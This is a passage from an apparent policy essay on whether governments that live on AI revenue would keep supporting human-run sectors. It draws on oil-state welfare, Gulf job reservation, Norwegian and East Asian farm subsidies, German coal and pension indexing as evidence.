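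People may feel little ownership of public money when they don't notice the taxes that fund it. In further games in Uganda, de la Cuesta and Martin (2020) found that players who paid a hidden tax felt limited ownership of the budget and were less willing to punish leaders who gave them little. A separate survey experiment indicated that Ugandans don't notice even very common taxes on purchases. *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom 2018) likewise found that, across 47 African countries, accountability was most closely linked to direct taxes, such as income tax.

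This is a problem for Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax. Shoppers would pay it in hundreds of small amounts that they might never add up, so they could fund the government without feeling like taxpayers. Shops could make the tax more noticeable by adding it at the till, as American shops usually do, instead of including it in the displayed price.

People notice a consumption tax when it is new. Ghana's government introduced a value-added tax at short notice in 1995. Dom describes the protests that followed, which grew into wider demands for political change and led the finance minister to resign. A government that raised its sales tax to 25% would probably face similar anger, though twenty years later most shoppers might no longer think about the tax.

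### Whether governments spend the money differently

Citizens' demands matter only if governments respond to them. Researchers can test whether they do by comparing local governments, because towns in one country share the same laws and national politics but often have different sources of money.

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the effects of extra property tax and extra oil royalties in Colombian municipalities. The extra property tax came from updates to the property register, which raise tax bills even if the mayor has done nothing to improve the town's finances. This helps separate the effect of the money from the effect of a competent mayor. Extra property tax improved local public services, and the comparison with royalties supports the view that governments serve people better when the money comes from their taxes.

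Part of the difference might come from how steady the revenue is, rather than from what citizens demand. A higher property valuation brings in money every year, while oil royalties rise and fall with the price of oil. A careful mayor may not want to hire a teacher with money that could be gone by the next budget. AI revenue could make officials hesitate in the same way if companies' tax payments collapsed during each investment boom and recovered afterwards. If the revenue were steady, this reason for spending it badly would not apply.

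Norway is more like the rich democracies that may one day rely on AI revenue. Some of its municipalities earn a lot from hydroelectric power because they have heavy rainfall and steep rivers. *Local Natural Resource Curse?* (Borge, Parmer and Torvik, 2012) examined whether hydropower income made municipalities less efficient at providing public services than income from other sources. It used rainfall and terrain to isolate the effect of the income, since councils can't choose either.

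Norwegian municipalities with higher incomes were less efficient. If a town's budget grows by 10% and its services improve by only 5%, for example, its efficiency has fallen. Hydropower income reduced efficiency no more than other income did, so the loss appears to come from higher income in general, whatever its source.

This is probably the most encouraging result for a democracy that expects to depend on AI revenue, but the municipalities had protections that a country might lack. Their residents still paid income tax, and a mayor with a large hydropower budget could not cancel an election or take control of the courts. A national government that drew most of its money from a few AI companies would have no higher government to restrain it.

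Efficiency is also a strange measure of success for the protected human sector, which is inefficient by design. If rich municipalities are less efficient partly because they employ more people than they need, voters who want to preserve human work might be happy with that. The overall figures do not separate this extra employment from other inefficiency, such as money spent on a needless town hall.

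### What people might demand from AI revenue

Citizens may keep making demands even if they pay no tax, provided they regard AI revenue as theirs, but it isn't obvious that they would. Oil lies under a country's land, and many constitutions declare it the property of the nation or the state. An AI company's profits look more like private earnings. People could argue that they have a claim to those profits because AI systems learned from human writing and depend on public electricity grids and courts. The companies would have an incentive to argue otherwise. If simple interventions can strengthen people's sense of ownership, others can presumably weaken it.

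The demands citizens make might not be for human work. The experiments measured whether people wanted to monitor officials or punish them for waste, not whether they would defend a teacher's job against a cheaper machine. A sense of ownership might even make voters more eager to take the money as a dividend. It also makes them more likely to watch the budget closely, which could hurt a human-run sector that costs more than its automated alternative.

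Loss aversion could help protect human-run sectors. People who have always had a human doctor may see it as a loss if their clinic closes, even if they never paid for it. The same people might care much less about opening a human-run clinic in a town that had never had one. That would make it easier to defend a protected sector set up before AI took over most of the work than to create one afterwards.

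Nobody can yet test whether citizens would demand less after generations without income tax. Paler's participants had 24 hours to return their postcards, Martin's players made their decisions during a game, and Weigel followed the effects of a real tax for little more than a year. None of these studies removed a tax that people had paid all their working lives. People who stop paying income tax at fifty may keep reading about the budget out of habit, while their grandchildren would have no memory of funding the state. The grandchildren might see AI revenue as their birthright and defend it fiercely, or hardly think about where the government gets its money.

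## When do oil-funded governments look after people they do not need for revenue?

Oil-funded governments differ widely in how they treat citizens who pay hardly any tax. Some offer free health care and a government job to almost any citizen who wants one, while others leave most people poor. Rulers have tended to be more generous when they had to win elections or feared a revolt. Norway also had the advantage of being a working democracy before it found oil.

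### Two oil states with similar incomes

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, mostly oil. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat throughout, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The gap may be even wider than these figures suggest, because the figure for Equatorial Guinea leaves out children who died after infancy.

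*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) uses this pair to introduce a disagreement among theories of oil states. Some theories predict that a ruler who lives on oil will neglect his people, others that he will spend the money on welfare to keep them quiet. Eibl and Hertog argue that he will normally keep the money for himself and a small circle, but will spend it on welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Welfare then helps him stay in power, and oil lets him pay for it without taxing the elite or cutting the army.

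The argument is based on the history of Oman. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country found oil in the mid-1960s, was obsessed with avoiding debt and refused to share the new wealth. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated Indians. In 1968 he budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education.

By then Said was fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 the rebels adopted an openly Marxist programme and set out to liberate the whole country. Their main grievance was that Omanis remained poor while oil income grew and people in neighbouring Gulf states prospered. Another movement formed on the mainland in 1969. When it attacked troops there in 1970, his son Qaboos overthrew Said with British support.

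Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools in Oman rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Qaboos could pay for both clinics and soldiers because the budget was growing so quickly. Defence and security took 45% of it in 1975, when it was more than six times as large as in 1973.

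Said thought schools would strengthen his opponents, while his son Qaboos thought they would win people over. In the earlier model of a ruler who wants to stay in office, growing oil revenue would make a ruler like Said less willing to build schools and one like Qaboos more willing.

The rebels had lost by 1976, and leftist movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the end of the decade, but the government kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare tends to last because withdrawing it would give opponents something to rally around. If they are right, a threat of a few years can lead to decades of benefits.

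Oman's history also has features that few countries share. British officials advised the government closely, and a family rivalry gave Qaboos personal reasons to distinguish himself from his father. But Eibl and Hertog describe similar welfare expansions in other Arabian monarchies, including some with no colonial presence and no palace coup.

This history contradicts a claim Irwin and colleagues make in arguing for a tax on the use of AI models. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have lost the incentive to look after them. Poverty on that scale is very hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality. In *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East*, Eibl also notes that the Arab Gulf's oil-rich states with small workforces, including Saudi Arabia, have all established generous welfare systems. Equatorial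 Guinea would have been a better example of an oil-funded government neglecting its citizens.

### Testing the threat of revolt

Eibl and Hertog then tested their argument on countries worldwide. They counted a country as threatened once experts judged that its regime faced substantial danger from a mass movement that wanted to change the political system and worked outside normal elections. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

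Like Masi and Ricciuti, they compared each country with a combination of others. Here, the comparison countries were unthreatened and had followed a similar path in health and education before the threat appeared. Suppose secondary enrolment rises from 20% to 30% in both the threatened country and its comparison before the threat. If enrolment then reaches 60% in the threatened country and 45% in the comparison, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

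The table gives the average effects over the 15 years after a threat began. The health and education scales run from 0, where at least 75% of people lack access to good basic services, to 4, where fewer than 5% lack it.

| Threat and type of country | Health access | Education access | Secondary enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement to take over the government, oil-rich | +0.25 | +0.22 | +15.0 points |
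| Movement to take over the government, oil-poor | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.5 points |
| Separatist movement, oil-rich | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.4 points |
| Separatist movement, oil-poor | +0.05 | −0.12 | −5.5 points |

Only oil-rich countries that faced a movement to take over the government improved consistently. A ruler without oil may be just as frightened, but has little left for schools after paying for soldiers. Separatists usually want to govern themselves, so a new hospital is less likely to satisfy them.

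The estimate for secondary enrolment in the first row is based on only nine threatened countries. Threats also do not arise at random, and poor services may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog argue that this would make their estimates too low, because a government that had been neglecting its people would first have to reverse a decline. A different statistical method produced a similar pattern for health, education access and secondary enrolment, but the result for primary schools was unclear.

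The effect also seems to depend on what the rebels want. It appeared when the movements were leftist, but not in the small group of religious and fascist movements. Leftists are more likely to demand a share of the country's wealth, a demand that a ruler can meet with welfare. Whether protests are violent may also matter. Eibl and Hertog cite research by Nimah Mazaheri on developing countries since 1990, in which oil was associated with more welfare when protests were peaceful and less when they were violent.

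Oil-rich rulers continued to use repression alongside welfare. Physical repression increased after every kind of threat, in both rich and poor countries. A family in an oil-rich country might get a free clinic and a better school while the police arrested a neighbour for joining the opposition.

Averages across all oil states can hide these differences. Most earlier studies linked resource income to worse health and education, but many compared oil states with other countries of the same average income. Oil can make a country rich within a few years, long before it has trained enough doctors and teachers, so its health and education look poor beside those of a country that became rich gradually. A few studies that compared countries by their characteristics before the oil income arrived found that resource income improved health and education.

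Eibl and Hertog measured health and schooling because the data on them were best. They had much less data on public jobs, which rulers also use to win support and which resemble protected human work more closely than clinics or cash benefits do.

### Reserved jobs in Kuwait and the Emirates

In Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, citizens hold comfortable public jobs, while foreigners fill most private ones. Citizens make up about 30% of the population in Kuwait and just over a tenth in the Emirates. The state employs roughly four in five working Kuwaitis, and most working Emiratis also have public jobs. Neither country taxes personal income.

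The political scientist Michael Herb compared Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). Both had enough oil revenue to give nearly all their citizens a public salary, but Kuwait had a much stronger parliament, whose elected members could question ministers and remove them through votes of no confidence. The Emirates have a mainly advisory council, with half its members elected by voters the rulers choose. Herb traces much of the difference to Iraq's claim to Kuwait when Kuwait became independent in 1961, which gave the Kuwaiti ruling family a strong reason to seek citizens' support.

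In most countries, voters want private companies to grow because these employ them and pay for public services. Kuwaiti voters had little reason to want this, since private companies mainly hired foreigners and paid little tax. Their representatives pressed for higher public salaries and more benefits, and often obstructed projects that would have helped business. The ruling families of the Emirates owned large stakes in land and companies, so they gained directly from growth. They welcomed foreign workers and investors on a scale that a parliament of citizens might have resisted, and Dubai became a world centre of trade and tourism.

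A society with a fast-growing AI-run economy could face a similar choice. If voters get nothing from AI companies, they may support restrictions that slow those companies' growth. Taxing the companies and spending the money on citizens would give voters a reason to allow that growth, but it would also increase the companies' leverage over the government.

The Emirates show that citizens can live well without much political power. Emiratis have a weaker parliament than Kuwaitis, but their rulers still provide them with jobs, housing and health care. This is easier with a small population. An oil income of $60 billion comes to $40,000 each for 1.5 million citizens but only $400 each for 150 million. The government of a country with 340 million people would need $13.6 trillion of AI revenue a year to have $40,000 for each person. A high income per person doesn't guarantee that a government will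 look after its people. Equatorial Guinea had about the same income per person as Oman but spent very little of it on the population.

These countries are probably the closest existing parallel to a society with a protected human sector. The government pays citizens to do work that foreigners would often do for less, using money that did not come from those citizens. Since 2022 the Emirates have also required private companies with at least 50 employees to increase the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year.

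The comparison is weaker for bargaining. Kuwait's oil belongs to the state and lies under Kuwaiti soil, so nobody can threaten to move it to another country. The companies that would like to hire fewer citizens supply little of the government's revenue. AI companies might want to take over the protected work while also paying most of the taxes that support it. That would give them far more influence over the protected work than a Kuwaiti building firm has over public employment.

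Unlike AI systems, foreign workers are people with their own claims to fair treatment, and employers have to recruit and pay each one. A foreign accountant may cost half as much as a citizen, but he will not become ten times more productive within a few years, as an AI system might. The economic cost of reserving jobs for citizens is therefore likely to grow much more slowly than the cost of keeping work from AI.

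The Gulf states also reserve jobs, but they do so to share oil money with citizens. A ministry clerk's job gives a citizen an income whether or not the ministry needs another clerk, while foreigners teach in schools and treat patients in hospitals. A protected human sector would exist partly because people wanted a person to teach their children or judge their case, and comfortable office jobs would not meet that need.

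In May 2024, Kuwait's emir suspended the parliament for up to four years. If public hiring and salaries hold up without elected members to defend them, they probably depend on more than the parliament's power, perhaps on the ruling family's fear of unrest or on habit.

### Norwegian farmers

Norway's small farming sector could not compete with imports without aid and supplies hardly any of the government's revenue. It accounted for about 0.45% of GDP in the last quarter of 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Norway GDP From Agriculture*. With forestry and fishing, the share is about 2%, according to the OECD.

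Norway's farmers nevertheless receive some of the most generous support in the world. According to the OECD's *Developments in agricultural policies and support by country* (2025), support made up between 40% and 49% of gross farm receipts in Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and South Korea in 2022–24, compared with an OECD average of 13%. Norway's figure was 47%, according to *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted*. This includes budget payments and the extra money farmers earn because tariffs keep food prices high. For every 100 kroner that farmers would have received without support, support added nearly 90.

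Norway's budget payments to farmers rose from 13.2 billion kroner in 2014 to 28.8 billion in 2025, according to *Ny landbrukspolitikk* (2025), a paper from the market-liberal think tank Civita. The agreement for 2026 comes to more than 800,000 kroner per farm. At the rate of late 2025, farming added about 25 billion kroner a year to GDP, less than the government paid to support it. But those payments were only about 0.5% of GDP, which a rich country can easily afford.

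Oil alone does not explain Norway's generous support for its farmers. Switzerland, Iceland and South Korea support theirs about as heavily without oil. Norway's system is also older than its oil industry. The basic agreement under which the government negotiates with farmers' organisations dates from 1950, and the first big oil discovery came in 1969. Norway shows that a government can become rich from oil and keep protecting a small sector it doesn't need for revenue, but it is much weaker evidence that oil money makes governments protective.

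Norway's farm policy has also changed as the worked budget example would predict. In that example, as the rest of the economy grows, a government has more reason to drop restrictions than subsidies. Norway has moved away from the most market-distorting support, such as high prices protected by tariffs, and now provides about half its support in other forms. Total support has fallen from the 59% of farm revenue reported in an earlier OECD review, even though budget payments have risen. International trade rules have pushed Norway in the same direction, so the cost to its own economy may not be the main reason.

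Protection has not kept most Norwegian farms in business. Their number fell from 99,400 in 1989 to about 37,000 in 2023, according to NIBIO, a Norwegian research institute. But the country's food self-sufficiency has mostly stayed between 45% and 55% since 1970. The government has protected farming across the country more successfully than the number of farmers. A protected school system could change in the same way, with a growing budget and full classrooms but one teacher supervising the AI tutors of 200 children. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how much of the work people must do.

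### Whose opinions count in Norway

Farmers are only one well-organised group. In *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy*, Mathisen (2023) examined whose views Norwegian policy follows more generally. He collected survey questions on 603 proposed changes in national policy between 1966 and 2014, estimated how support varied by income, and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. His main analysis used 397 of the proposals, to match earlier American research.

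Public opinion clearly mattered. A proposal with 20% support had a 17% chance of adoption, and one with 80% support had a 41% chance. But rich and poor people often agree, so a proposal the poor supported may have been adopted because the rich supported it too. Mathisen therefore looked separately at proposals on which the two groups' support differed by at least 10 percentage points.

| Group | Chance of adoption with 20% support in the group | Chance of adoption with 80% support in the group |
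|---|---|---|
| Affluent, when they disagree with the poor | 13% | 59% |
| Poor, when they disagree with the affluent | 28% | 33% |
| Affluent, when they disagree with the middle | 15% | 59% |
| Middle, when they disagree with the affluent | 30% | 33% |

When groups disagreed, policy followed the affluent, and the views of poor and middle-income people had no detectable effect. Influence was therefore very unequal even in a stable democracy with strong unions and strict limits on political advertising. This pattern stayed fairly constant over five decades, during which Norway went from having no oil to being one of the richest oil producers. There is thus no obvious sign that oil revenue made the government listen less to poorer citizens, but Mathisen did not design the study to isolate the effect of oil.

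Economic policy was a partial exception. There, the views of the poor seemed to matter as well as those of the affluent, though this estimate rests on only 49 proposals and is only borderline statistically significant. Mathisen suggests that unions and the political left may have helped poorer voters. Oil money may have helped too, because it let the government pay for generous benefits while keeping taxes lower than it otherwise could. It usually funded extra spending each year equal to about 5% of non-oil GDP. AI revenue could ease conflicts in the same way, but money cannot settle every dispute about protected work, because some choices, such as whether a court has a human judge, leave no room for compromise.

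In Norway, education mattered more than income for influence on policy. Policy tended to reflect the views of highly educated people even when they earned little, while rich people with little education had no clear influence. In the United States, high income seemed to be enough without high education. The Norwegian pattern is fairly encouraging for a protected human sector in a country like Norway, because teachers are overrepresented among Norwegians with high education and low incomes. Highly educated people likely have this influence partly because most politicians are highly educated too. If AI made long professional training rarer, teachers and politicians might have less in common.

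All these results are correlations. Politicians can persuade voters as well as follow them, and educated people may pick up politicians' views faster than others. Policy would then appear to respond to educated voters when politicians had partly shaped those voters' views.

People can also be demanding about money they did not pay in tax, as Norwegians have been. Their government saves much of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad, and many voters came to think that it was spending too little at home. Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, found that this discontent had most likely contributed to a decline in political trust. He suggests that citizens came to expect more from the state because of its large role in the oil industry, and he considers the Norwegian problem a mild form of the resource curse.

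Such discontent could push a government to spend more on public services, but voters might equally ask for tax cuts or cash. A government that saved most of its AI revenue while closing village schools would struggle to explain why it couldn't afford teachers.

### Elections, threats and older institutions

An oil-funded government can provide for its citizens without free elections, as Oman and the Emirates have, or without fearing a revolution, as Norway has. Equatorial Guinea has no competitive elections and apparently no opposition strong enough to make its ruler share the money. Norway kept taxing its citizens during its oil boom and needed ordinary taxpayers for most of its revenue. The other three governments did not need them for most of theirs during their own booms.

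Institutions may protect people better if they are older than the oil money, because a ruler can more easily take back what he has granted. Kuwait had exported oil for well over a decade when it wrote the constitution that created its parliament, and its emirs suspended that parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Norway's parliament dates from 1814, and when oil money arrived, the country's parties, courts and unions did not owe their position to the people who controlled the revenue. Two countries that differ in many other ways cannot establish a general rule, but the contrast supports setting up protection for human work, and the bodies that will defend it, before AI revenue becomes large.

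Elections and revolts also protect different things. A rebel movement that demands a fair share of national wealth may accept free health care, cheap housing or a monthly payment, though its supporters might also want public jobs. After protests broke out in Oman in 2011, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs. But few people who were otherwise comfortable would risk their lives to keep human judges in criminal courts. Voters can defend such a rule at much less personal risk.

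Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in an autocracy run with advanced AI. They argue that the threat leaves the ruler's incentives unchanged, so he could return to repression once the danger had passed. They also expect AI to make revolts much harder, because surveillance systems could identify organisers early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse.

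Oman's history counts somewhat against the first objection, since its welfare system outlasted the rebels by decades. But the government remained vulnerable to revolt, and it may have kept paying for welfare partly because cuts would have been dangerous. The second objection is therefore stronger. In Eibl and Hertog's account, a ruler chooses welfare partly because repression can fail, for instance when soldiers change sides. A ruler who relied on drones, which have no relatives in the crowd, would have less reason to worry about disloyal troops.

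Growing AI revenue would have the opposite effect, because satisfying people would take a smaller share of it. Suppose again that a ruler values staying in power at one year's revenue. In the worked example, the subsidy for human work takes 16% of revenue in year 30 and less than 4% in year 50. Leaving aside the tax that protected workers pay back, he would keep the subsidy in year 30 if ending it raised his risk of overthrow by more than 16 percentage points. In year 50, an increase of 4 points would be enough. Better surveillance would lead him to end the subsidy only if it reduced the danger faster than growth reduced the subsidy's share of revenue. If surveillance removed the danger completely, fear of revolt would give him no reason to pay anything.

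The same technology could weaken the protection that elections provide. A government that can identify every organiser and no longer depends on the loyalty of soldiers has less to fear from refusing to leave office after losing a vote. When Norway's oil money arrived, its army, police and civil service consisted of people who could refuse an illegal order. A democracy that automated those jobs before it relied on AI revenue would be in a much weaker position than Norway was in 1969.

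## Do governments abandon sectors that shrink?

Farming has shrunk in every rich country, and as it did, governments usually went from taxing farmers to subsidising them. Economists call this the developmental paradox. Governments that favoured only the activities that fund them would have lost interest in farming instead. The paradox is the strongest evidence against the claim that protection for human work will fade as its share of revenue falls.

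### Farm support in East Asia

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan became rich within a lifetime. Honma and Hayami (2007), in *Distortions to Agricultural Incentives in Japan, Korea and Taiwan*, estimated the percentage by which government policy raised farmers' earnings. A rate of 50% means that farmers received 150 for produce that would otherwise have earned them 100. A negative rate means that policy lowered their earnings.

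| Period | Japan: farming's share of GDP | Japan: support rate | South Korea: farming's share of GDP | South Korea: support rate | Taiwan: farming's share of GDP | Taiwan: support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–59 | 17.4% | 39% | 46.9% | −3% | 28.9% | −12% |
| 1970–74 | 4.2% | 47% | 29.2% | 36% | 15.3% | 9% |
| 1980–84 | 2.4% | 87% | 16.2% | 91% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1990–94 | 1.7% | 119% | 8.9% | 165% | 4.0% | 37% |
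| 2000–04 | 1.1% | 125% | 4.9% | 149% | 2.0% | 60% |

The GDP shares are for the first year of each period, and Taiwan's last support rate covers only 2000–02. Honma and Hayami could compare prices directly for only part of farm output and had to make assumptions about the rest. But the trend is too large for those assumptions to explain. By 2000–04, Japanese rice farmers received about seven times the world price.

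The years before the table begins count just as much against the argument about AI revenue, because governments that depended on farmers for money taxed them heavily. In late nineteenth-century Japan, about 90% of direct taxes fell on farming, which received less than a quarter of government subsidies. Taiwan's government later made farmers sell it rice below the market price and trade more rice for fertiliser on poor terms. Until 1963, this hidden tax was worth more than all the island's income tax.

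Governments also invested in farming, however. The Japanese government paid for agricultural research and irrigation, which raised rice yields. Both policies fit the earlier model of a ruler who wants only revenue. But as their sector shrank, farmers gained protection, which such a ruler would have no reason to provide.

Rates of support later fell, to 79% in Japan and 97% in South Korea in 2005–07, although such rates also fall when world prices rise and policy stays the same. In 2022–24, support made up 32% of Japanese farm receipts, according to *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted*. That is equivalent to a rate of about 47%, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. In Europe, support made up 16.4% of farm receipts.

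Support for farming across 56 countries reached a record of more than $950 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). It had grown by nearly 15% in two years, faster than farm production, after decades of declining relative to production. Part of the recent increase in rich countries was one-off aid after disasters, so the increase may not all last. Governments were still paying to support farming even though it had long mattered little to the budget in most of these countries.

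### Why a smaller group can get more

A subsidy becomes cheaper for everyone else as the group that receives it shrinks. Suppose a country of 100 people pays each farmer $10,000 a year. If 40 of them farm, each of the other 60 pays about $6,700. If only four farm, each of the other 96 pays about $420. According to the OECD, budget payments to agriculture averaged 0.4% of GDP in 2024 and had generally fallen since 2004.

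South Korea tried to support its farmers before it could easily afford to. In the 1970s, the government bought rice and barley at high prices and sold them to consumers for less. It covered much of the loss by borrowing from the central bank, which added to inflation.

Import barriers also became easier to bear as food took up less of household spending. In Japan, its share fell from 52% in 1955 to 17% in 1995. Employers had once opposed expensive rice because they had to pay workers enough to eat, but they could tolerate it as wages rose and industry came to rely less on cheap labour. Honma and Hayami add that employers wanted farmers as allies against trade unions and the left.

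In Japan in 2000–04, import barriers still provided nearly all the support for the main farm products, although the earlier budget example suggests that governments will drop restrictions before subsidies. Shoppers paid for the barriers through higher prices, so the cost never appeared in the budget. A ban on AI judges would have the same political advantage, since the government would not have to fund it each year. Japan began to relax its barriers mainly because food-exporting countries, especially the United States, demanded access to its market.

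#### Organising a small group

Mancur Olson gave another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A tariff might be worth $100 million to an industry of ten equal firms and cost a million consumers $120 each. Each firm would gain $10 million, so any one of them would profit from paying for a $5 million lobbying campaign alone. No consumer would spend even a day fighting the tariff to save $120, and in such a large group everyone is tempted to leave the work to others.

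Shrinking gives farmers only limited help in organising, because even a shrunken farm sector can have hundreds of thousands of members. Olson thought large groups organised mainly when they could offer members something besides lobbying, as farm cooperatives did by selling supplies and insurance. Teachers' and nurses' unions can do the same. But if a handful of companies ran most of the AI economy, under Olson's theory they would find it easier to organise than the much larger group of people paying for human schools.

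Farmers' influence also seems to peak as farming shrinks, then fall. An earlier study by Honma and Hayami, covering 15 countries up to 1980, found that it was greatest when farming made up 4–5% of GDP or 5–8% of the workforce. Below that, farmers apparently had too few votes or too little money to benefit fully from being united. A protected human sector could shrink to 2% of GDP and still employ most people who had jobs, so its share of output might be a poor measure of its voting power.

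#### Why declining industries lobby harder

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud observe in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) that the most protected industries in the United States and Europe, including textiles, steel and shipbuilding, had been declining for decades. They argue that growing industries have less to gain from lobbying, although they have more money for it, because new competitors would take the benefit.

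Suppose a steel mill has to earn $10 million a year to justify the cost of building it. In a growing market, mills earn $10 million, and a tariff raises this to $14 million. Other investors then build mills until earnings fall back to $10 million. In a declining market, existing mills earn only $4 million, and the tariff raises this to $8 million. Nobody builds a new mill for that return, so the existing owners keep the extra $4 million and have a good reason to lobby for the tariff.

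Much of the evidence suggests that governments tend to protect shrinking sectors. Several studies have found that American industries received more protection when they grew slowly or lost ground to imports. Trade law also generally allows governments to restrict imports to protect an established industry from injury, but not to help a promising one expand. There is less support for the specific claim about sunk investment. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud mention early results from American lobbying data that agreed with it in only some versions of the analysis. Decline also doesn't guarantee protection. When the wages of unskilled Americans fell in the 1980s, the government helped only a few well-organised groups, such as clothing workers.

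The theory may apply less well to human teachers. A steel tariff attracts no newcomers because people can invest more profitably elsewhere. If AI had taken most other jobs, teaching would be one of the best jobs left, and any pay rise would attract many applicants. The government could then cut salaries and still fill every post. Teachers could prevent this only by limiting entry, for example through strict licensing or a fixed pay scale. AI companies might be able to keep what they gained from lobbying even while growing, because few newcomers could afford to compete with them.

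#### Known losers and unknown winners

Two other explanations apply better to human-run sectors. The economist Anne Krueger suggested one of them, that people care more about individuals they can identify than about strangers. People in a town know the nurse who would lose her job but can't identify who would benefit from the cheaper clinic.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that uncertainty about who will benefit can block a reform even if most people would gain from it. In an example that Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe, 45% of workers are in an industry that a reform would help and 55% are in one it would hurt. After the reform, 60% would work in the favoured industry. But a worker in the other industry has only a 15 in 55 chance, about 27%, of moving to the favoured one, so all 55% may vote against the reform. Workers in a protected human sector might reject automation for the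 same reason, even if the government assured them that most people would be better off.

### Protection that only slows the decline

Rising support does not mean that an industry survives. Arye Hillman modelled this in 1982 with a government that wants as much political support as it can get. As Ethier (2011), in *The Political-Support View of Protection*, sets it out, support depends on two effects of the government's own policy:

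support = *f*(industry's gain from protection, rise in consumer prices)

The first effect increases support and the second reduces it. Suppose the world price of a product falls from 100 to 80. A tariff that brought the domestic price back up to 100 would fully protect the industry, but consumers would get none of the benefit of cheaper imports. The government does better with a smaller tariff that brings the domestic price to somewhere between 80 and 100, perhaps 88. The price the industry receives then falls by 12 instead of 20, so the industry still shrinks, but more slowly.

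The same reasoning suggests that as AI made teaching cheaper, a government might let some of the saving reach parents and taxpayers and spend the rest on keeping human teachers. Each further fall in the cost of AI would lead to a new compromise with fewer teachers, even if the government never turned against them.

Economists disagree about how such a decline ends. In a 1986 model by James Cassing and Hillman, workers leave gradually until the industry suddenly loses its political influence and collapses. The decline is smoother in Brainard and Verdier's model, from *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (1993). An industry with a tariff has less need to adapt, so it stays larger, and a larger industry lobbies harder for the next tariff. The decline slows over time, and the industry never shrinks as far as it would have without protection. They find that a sudden collapse requires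 special conditions, such as a fixed cost of lobbying. For example, if an office and staff in the capital cost $5 million a year whatever the industry's size, the remaining firms will at some point stop paying for them.

#### German hard coal

German hard coal mining declined over a long period and then ended. The mines depended heavily on subsidies after a crisis in 1958, according to Storchmann's *The Rise and Fall of German Hard Coal Subsidies*. Clean Energy Wire reports that the number of miners fell from about 600,000 in the 1950s to 4,500 in 2017. It also cites an estimate by Green Budget Germany, a campaign group, that support between 1970 and 2016 totaled as much as €337 billion, or about €7 billion a year.

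Other counts cover shorter periods. The broadcaster DW puts state subsidies since 1998 at more than €49 billion. Arab News' *End of an era* (2018) reports more than €40 billion in federal funds over the same period, plus another €2.7 billion due by 2022, after the mines closed.

In 2007, Germany's government, coal industry and unions agreed to end hard coal mining by 2018, with early retirement for miners. The last mine stopped producing in December 2018. By then a tonne cost about €250 to mine and sold for about €80. Output in 2017 was 3.7 million tonnes, according to the economics ministry (BMWK). Covering the gap on that output would have cost about €630 million a year, or €140,000 for each remaining miner, which Germany could easily have afforded.

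Coal therefore counts against a simple reading of the farm evidence, because it shows that a small, well-organised group that costs little to support can still lose that support. Once the cost per job becomes extremely high, a government may prefer to pay people to leave. But the last mine closed about sixty years after the first crisis, and the government protected the miners better than it protected their industry. Human teachers could get the same settlement, with generous pensions for those already in post and no one hired to replace them.

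### Support that stays but falls behind

Pensioners can receive a great deal from a government without earning much that it can tax. This is partly because they vote more than younger people. According to the US Census Bureau, 76% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also have reason to support pensions, since most expect to retire one day and many would have to support their parents if the state did not. Pensioners have also usually paid taxes in the past, which gives them a claim that people who had never worked would lack.

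Yet even pensioners can fall behind workers for decades. Until 1980, British governments had to raise the basic state pension in line with prices or earnings, whichever grew faster. Margaret Thatcher's government then tied it to prices alone. The pension still bought the same goods each year, but it fell from about 26% of average earnings in 1979 to about 16% in 2008. Over those years, earnings grew only about 1.7% a year faster than the pension.

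The change was probably hard to fight because no government had to announce a cut. The most visible protest came in 2000, when low inflation produced a rise of just 75 pence a week. The government restored the link with earnings in 2011 and promised to raise the pension by the highest of earnings growth, price growth or 2.5%. Pensioners' votes did eventually matter, but only after a generation had retired and died without the link.

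Faster growth would make a rule like Britain's 1980 pension rule much more damaging. If the economy grew 10% a year faster than a price-linked subsidy for human schools, the subsidy would fall as far behind in five years as the British pension did in 29.

Japan's rice farmers obtained a better rule in 1960, when the government began setting the price it paid for rice by a formula meant to close the gap between farm incomes and incomes elsewhere. The price rose with industrial wages, and farm workers' incomes began to catch up with those of factory workers. A side effect, which matters less for teaching, was that farmers grew far more rice than people wanted, and from 1969 the government had to limit how much land they could plant.

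#### American public spending

Dynan and colleagues found that the US budget contains several rules like Britain's. A new retiree's Social Security pension is linked to wages, but from then on it rises only with prices. Suppose a woman retires on 40% of the average wage. If wages grow 1.5% a year faster than prices, her pension will be worth about 30% of the average wage after twenty years. If AI raises the difference to 3%, her pension will be worth 22%.

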